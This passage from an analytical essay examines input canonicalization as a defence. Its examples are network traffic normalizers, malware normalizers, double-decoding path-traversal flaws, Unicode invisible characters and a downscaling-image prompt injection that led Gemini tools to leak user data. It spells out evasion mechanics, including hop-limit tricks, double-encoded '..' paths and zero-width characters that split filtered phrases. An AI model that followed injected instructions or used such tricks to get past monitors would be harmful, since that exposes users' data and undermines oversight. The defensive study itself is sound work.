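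Suppose the monitor searches for the word "root". The attacker sends two versions of each letter in separate packets with the same position number, one from "root" and one from "nice". Each packet has a hop limit that every router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the limit reaches zero. The attacker sets the limits so that the letters of "nice" pass the monitor but expire before they reach the target, which therefore receives "root". The monitor has seen two candidates for each of four letters, or 16 possible words. It could track them all, but the number doubles with every further letter. Even if all the packets arrived, the monitor would need information on whether the target's operating system keeps the first or the second version of a letter.

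A traffic normalizer sits on the link, so every packet passes through it. It stores the first version of each letter and overwrites any later version that differs. In Handley and colleagues' example, the first versions spell "noct", so the monitor and the target both receive "noct" and the attack fails.

This works because the target also receives the normalized data. Many proposed defenses for AI systems lack that advantage. For example, if a company canonicalizes a program for an AI reviewer but then runs the original, any mistake in the canonicalizer makes the code the model approved differ from the code that runs.

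To find ambiguities, Handley and colleagues went through the packet headers of the main internet protocols field by field. They identified 73 normalizations and implemented 54. They recommend normalizing a field even when they know of no attack that uses it, because this may stop an attack they have overlooked. But some normalizations interfere with legitimate traffic:

| Normalization | Ambiguity it removes | Cost |
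|---|---|---|
| Raise low hop limits | Packets that the monitor sees but the target never receives | Breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on expiring packets |
| Clear the "don't fragment" flag | Large packets that a router inside the network would drop | Breaks the method senders use to find the largest packet a route can carry |
| Reassemble fragmented packets | Overlapping fragments with different contents | Uses memory, which an attacker can try to exhaust |
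| Remove the window scaling option | A setting that the normalizer cannot recover after a restart | Slows fast long-distance connections |

Normalizers leave some ambiguities unresolved. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, lets a sender mark one byte as urgent. If the sender marks the "b" in "robot", the receiving program gets either "robot" or "root", depending on one of its settings. The normalizer has no access to that setting, so it can't determine which word the program will receive. Handley and colleagues expect little harm in practice because the programs they know of keep the same setting for a whole connection, so the monitor has only two possibilities to track.

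The researchers tested the normalizer on recorded traffic, some of it edited to contain rare ambiguities. It made 112,308 changes to a sample of 100,000 packets from a research laboratory's internet link. Nearly all were routine, such as raising a hop limit, so most of what a normalizer alters is probably innocent. The researchers also ran each output through the normalizer a second time to check that nothing more changed. A canonicalizer for AI inputs should pass this test too, since a text already in normal form should stay as it is. The tests showed that the normalizer removed known ambiguities at an acceptable speed, but they did not measure how well it worked against intruders.

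### Viruses that rewrite themselves

Virus scanners usually look for signatures, which are patterns of bytes or instructions from known malware. Malware writers respond by changing the code without changing what it does. Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues built a normalizer that reverses three common changes before the scanner runs (*Malware Normalization*, 2005). It puts reordered instructions back in sequence, deletes code that has no effect, and unpacks programs whose real code is compressed or encrypted.

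To unpack a program, the normalizer runs it in an emulator and records everything the program writes to memory. As soon as the program tries to execute something it has written, the normalizer stops it and saves the written code as a separate program. If that program is also packed, the normalizer repeats the process.

The researchers altered copies of two families of real viruses, Beagle and Netsky, and gave them to four commercial scanners. The table shows the share that each scanner detected before and after normalization. For reordering and junk, the figures are for changes to half of the program:

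| Scanner | Reordered code | Junk code | Packed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 60.0% → 75.6% |
| McAfee | 50.8% → 100% | 44.0% → 100% | 57.8% → 94.4% |
| Sophos | 5.0% → 100% | 27.0% → 100% | 58.9% → 83.3% |
| ClamAV | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 28.9% → 82.2% |

Norton and ClamAV didn't need help with the first two changes because their signatures matched the virus's data, which those changes leave alone.

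The scanners missed some packed code because their signatures did not match the normal form. Some signatures depended on the address where a program starts, which unpacking had changed. When the researchers corrected the address by hand, the scanners detected those viruses reliably. ClamAV sometimes had a signature only for the packed version of a virus, so unpacking removed the pattern it needed to match.

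The normalizer can fail on code whose jumps depend on opaque predicates, and it relies on programs unpacking themselves the same way whatever their input. The unpacked programs generally don't run, because the normalizer doesn't restore the list of system libraries they need. A scanner can still check them, but they are unsuitable for a defense that executes the normalized code. The researchers made all the variants themselves, though they used packers popular with malware writers. They report detection rates only for malware, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

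Metamorphic viruses rewrite their own code each time they spread. Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues (2006), in *Normalizing Metamorphic Malware Using Term Rewriting*, studied one called W32.Evol, which could produce at least 10^686 different versions in a single generation. They read its code to find the rules it used, then turned the rules around so that each one made the program shorter or otherwise simpler. This guaranteed termination but not confluence. Two of the reversed rules, for example, work like this:

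```
mov eax, 4; push eax    →   push 4
push eax; mov eax, 9    →   push eax
```

The instruction `mov` puts a number in eax, a storage slot in the processor, and `push` saves a value for later. Both rules are safe only if the program doesn't use the value in eax afterward. In the sequence `mov eax, 4; push eax; mov eax, 9`, applying the top rule first gives `push 4; mov eax, 9`, which neither rule can simplify. Applying the bottom rule first gives `mov eax, 4; push eax`, which the top rule turns into `push 4`. Knuth-Bendix completion makes both orders give `push 4` by adding a rule that rewrites `push 4; mov eax, 9` as `push 4`.

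The full system had 55 rules, and all but five overlapped with another rule. Walenstein and colleagues tested it on 26 versions of the virus from six generations. By the sixth generation, the virus had grown from 2,182 lines to an average of 8,455. Without completion, the rules reduced these versions to about 2,204 lines, of which 98.3% matched the normal form of the original. After the researchers added the missing rules by hand, the system reduced all 26 versions to the same 2,166 lines.

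This is an unusually clear success for exact canonicalization against a real attacker's tool, but it required the full list of the attacker's rules, and the attacker had not designed them to resist normalization. In a 2008 sequel, *Constructing malware normalizers using term rewriting*, Walenstein and colleagues proved that constructing such a normalizer is undecidable in general, even when the virus's rules are known. Malware authors could therefore look for rules that are hard to complete.

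The prototype also did not check that eax was free, so it applied rules wrongly at two or three places in the program. Walenstein and colleagues consider this tolerable because a harmless program is unlikely to differ from W32.Evol by only a few lines. Such errors would be riskier for an AI reviewer, since one wrongly deleted line can add or hide a bug.

### Checking before decoding

Web servers provide the best-documented examples of normalizers that fail because of their place in a larger system. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check an input before canonicalizing it. In its example, a program should open files only in the folder `/safe_dir/`, so it checks that the requested path starts with that name. An attacker requests `/safe_dir/../`, which passes the check. The program then canonicalizes the path to `/`, the top of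 the file system, because `..` means the parent folder. The remedy is to canonicalize the path before checking it.

A second round of decoding can reopen the hole. Web addresses may contain any character as a percent sign and a two-digit code, so a dot can be `%2e` and the percent sign itself `%25`. CERT/CC's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001) describes a flaw in Microsoft's web server, which decoded each file name, checked it, and then decoded it again. Here is how such a server would handle two requests for a file outside the public folder:

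| Step | Encoded once | Encoded twice |
|---|---|---|
| Request | `/public/%2e%2e/private.txt` | `/public/%252e%252e/private.txt` |
| First decoding | `/public/../private.txt` | `/public/%2e%2e/private.txt` |
| Check for `..` | Rejected | Accepted |
| Second decoding | | `/public/../private.txt` |
| File opened | | `/private.txt` |

In Microsoft's server, the flaw let strangers run commands on the machine. Apache, another widely used web server, had a similar problem 20 years later. Attackers were already exploiting a flaw in how version 2.4.49 handled paths, and the developers released version 2.4.50 to fix it. 0xbigshaq (2021) explains in *Hacking Apache servers like it's 2004 (CVE-2021-41773)* that the new version blocked dots written as `%2e`, but a later part of the server decoded the path again after the normalizer had finished, so encoding the dots twice got around the fix.

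The normalizer has to decode exactly as many times as the component that uses the result, and by the same rules. Decoding until nothing changes creates a different error. If a file's real name is `a%20b`, the correct request for it is `a%2520b`. A normalizer that decodes this twice gets `a b`, which may be another file with other permissions, so it would check one file while the server opened another. MITRE's *CWE-174*, the catalogue's entry on double decoding, adds that two components may also assume different character encodings, so that one treats as a command what the other treated as ordinary text.

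This requirement is hard to meet when a language model uses the result. A web server decodes a path a fixed number of times, but a model may decode character codes, reversed words or hidden text whenever the context suggests it, as Graves's tests with invisible characters showed. Nobody can list all the decoding a model might do. A filter that searches a prompt for forbidden phrases before the model decodes it has the same flaw as Microsoft's server.

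### Invisible characters

Unicode's standard normal forms look like a natural first step for cleaning a prompt, but their purpose is to make equivalent spellings match, not to remove hidden text. NFC merges different ways of storing the same character, and NFKC also replaces many stylistic variants with ordinary characters:

| Input | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "e" followed by a separate accent | é | é |
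| Full-width `＜` | Unchanged | `<` |
| Two-dot leader `‥`, a single character | Unchanged | `..` |
| Cyrillic "о" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Zero-width space | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Character that reverses text direction | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Invisible copy of a Latin letter | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Neither form removes any of the invisible characters. NFKC can also create the characters a filter is meant to block. For example, a program that rejects `..` before applying NFKC will accept a path containing the two-dot leader, which NFKC then turns into `..`. The rule about checking last therefore applies here too.

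Unicode defines a stricter mapping, NFKC_Casefold, that deletes the invisible characters in the table. But it is meant for comparing names, and it also converts text to lower case and removes the joiners that some scripts and emoji need. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales contain characters from the block of invisible Latin letters, so a designer who wants to keep those flags has to allow their specific sequences and delete characters from the block everywhere else.

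### Images that change when resized

Many AI products shrink large images before the model reads them to save computing time. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) shows that an attacker can use this step to deliver a prompt injection. The security firm made images that look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions once shrunk. The attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini web and programming interfaces, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark, an AI agent. In some of these systems, including the command-line tool, the instructions made the AI send the user's private data to the attacker.

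The attack is possible because some ways of shrinking an image discard most of its pixels. Suppose a program reduces an image to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. In a dark area, every pixel has a brightness of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker takes the pixel that the program will keep and raises its brightness to 80. The block's average brightness rises only to 23.75, which a viewer will hardly notice, but the shrunken image contains a pixel of 80 next to others of 20. By choosing which blocks to alter, the attacker can write text that is legible in the shrunken image. If the program averaged all 16 pixels instead, the new pixel would have a brightness of about 24, and the text would be nearly as faint as it was at full size.

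According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, the researchers hid their text mostly in dark regions of the images. The article also says their free tool, Anamorpher, generates such images automatically. Open Source For You's *Trail Of Bits Launches Anamorpher, Open Source Tool Exposing Data-Theft Prompts* traces the idea to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig, so the weakness had been public for about five years when Trail of Bits demonstrated it in these products.

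Resizing resembles canonicalization because it converts many different large images into the same small one. Here that helps the attacker, who can pick the most innocent-looking of the large images that shrink to the desired text. Several of the diffusion purifiers tested on photographs also shrink images before cleaning them, so adding one to a product could introduce this weakness. The Black Hat Europe summary of a 2025 talk on the attack lists other preprocessing steps that attackers might exploit, including audio conversion and dithering, which imitates missing colors with patterns of dots.

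CyberInsider reports that Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload sizes instead of shrinking images and, where a product must shrink them, showing users the version that the model will receive. Like the traffic normalizer, this preview gives both parties, here the user and the model, the same data. It would help most in command-line tools, where users may never see the shrunken image, according to SecurityWeek. Trail of Bits also recommends that products ask users to confirm sensitive actions, which limits the damage from instructions that nobody spots.

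### A canonicalization layer for grant applications

Research grant applicants have an obvious motive to mislead an AI system that scores their proposals. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for funding agencies that cleans each document before the model reads it and keeps a record of the cleaning. Nobody has tested the design yet.

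The software first hashes the original file, then discards metadata, comments, hidden layers and revision history, keeping only the visible text and section headings. It removes zero-width characters, soft hyphens and characters that change text direction, and searches for phrases such as "assign maximum score". It also looks for unusual amounts of blank space, which may contain white text on a white background. Finally, it hashes the cleaned version. The model runs on protected hardware that signs a record of both hashes, the model, the scoring rules and the result. A human panel makes the funding decision.

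The cleaning happens outside the protected hardware, so the signature doesn't prove that it was done correctly. But an auditor with the original file can repeat the cleaning and compare hashes. This check wouldn't be reliable if a paraphrasing model did the cleaning.

Everything suspicious goes into a sanitization report, so the cleaning doesn't erase the evidence of an attack. The report also makes false alarms less harmful. A proposal to study prompt injection might well quote the forbidden phrases, and a person who reads the report can recognize that.

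An agency would need to address several details before using the design. Bicakci lists searching for suspicious phrases before removing invisible characters. If software ran the steps in that order, an applicant could put a zero-width space inside "maximum", and the search would miss a phrase that the next step then restored. The list also includes removing "Unicode control characters", but Unicode classifies the invisible Latin letters as format characters, not control characters, so a programmer who followed the wording literally would leave them in. Bicakci also names look-alike letters as a threat, but none of the cleaning rules covers them.

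Bicakci acknowledges that no list of rules can cover every way to hide text in a document, and calls for a formal proof that the cleaning works for defined document formats. Such a proof wouldn't cover a visible paragraph that praises the proposal in terms the model scores highly. The design relies on keeping the model and scoring rules secret to make such paragraphs harder to write.

### The missing successes

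Public records of normalizers consist mostly of failures, because vulnerability databases record the attacks that normalizers miss and omit the ones they block. Similarly, Trail of Bits' list of vulnerable products shows that the attack was practical in 2025, but not what share of AI products it would work on.

Counts of known failures are hard to interpret. By mid-2026, Radical Notion's *CWE-180*, a page that tracks software flaws, listed 45 cases of checking input before canonicalizing it. Of these, 39 dated from 2026 and three from 2025. The 2026 cases include a critical one in Varnish Cache, software that speeds up websites. The mistake is clearly still common, but the increase doesn't prove that it has become 13 times as common. The page attributes only three cases to all the years before 2025, while MITRE's entry for the same weakness gives several examples from that period. Labels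 also vary. MITRE's *CVE-2021-41773* classifies the first Apache flaw as path traversal, a different weakness.

Companies that sell security products test them against evasion, but a 2007 post on an IDS mailing list noted that such tests were proprietary, so outsiders could not judge the results. An agency that adopted Bicakci's design could do better by publishing totals from its sanitization reports. These would show how many hidden instructions the cleaning rules caught, and from how many applicants, but not how many the rules missed.
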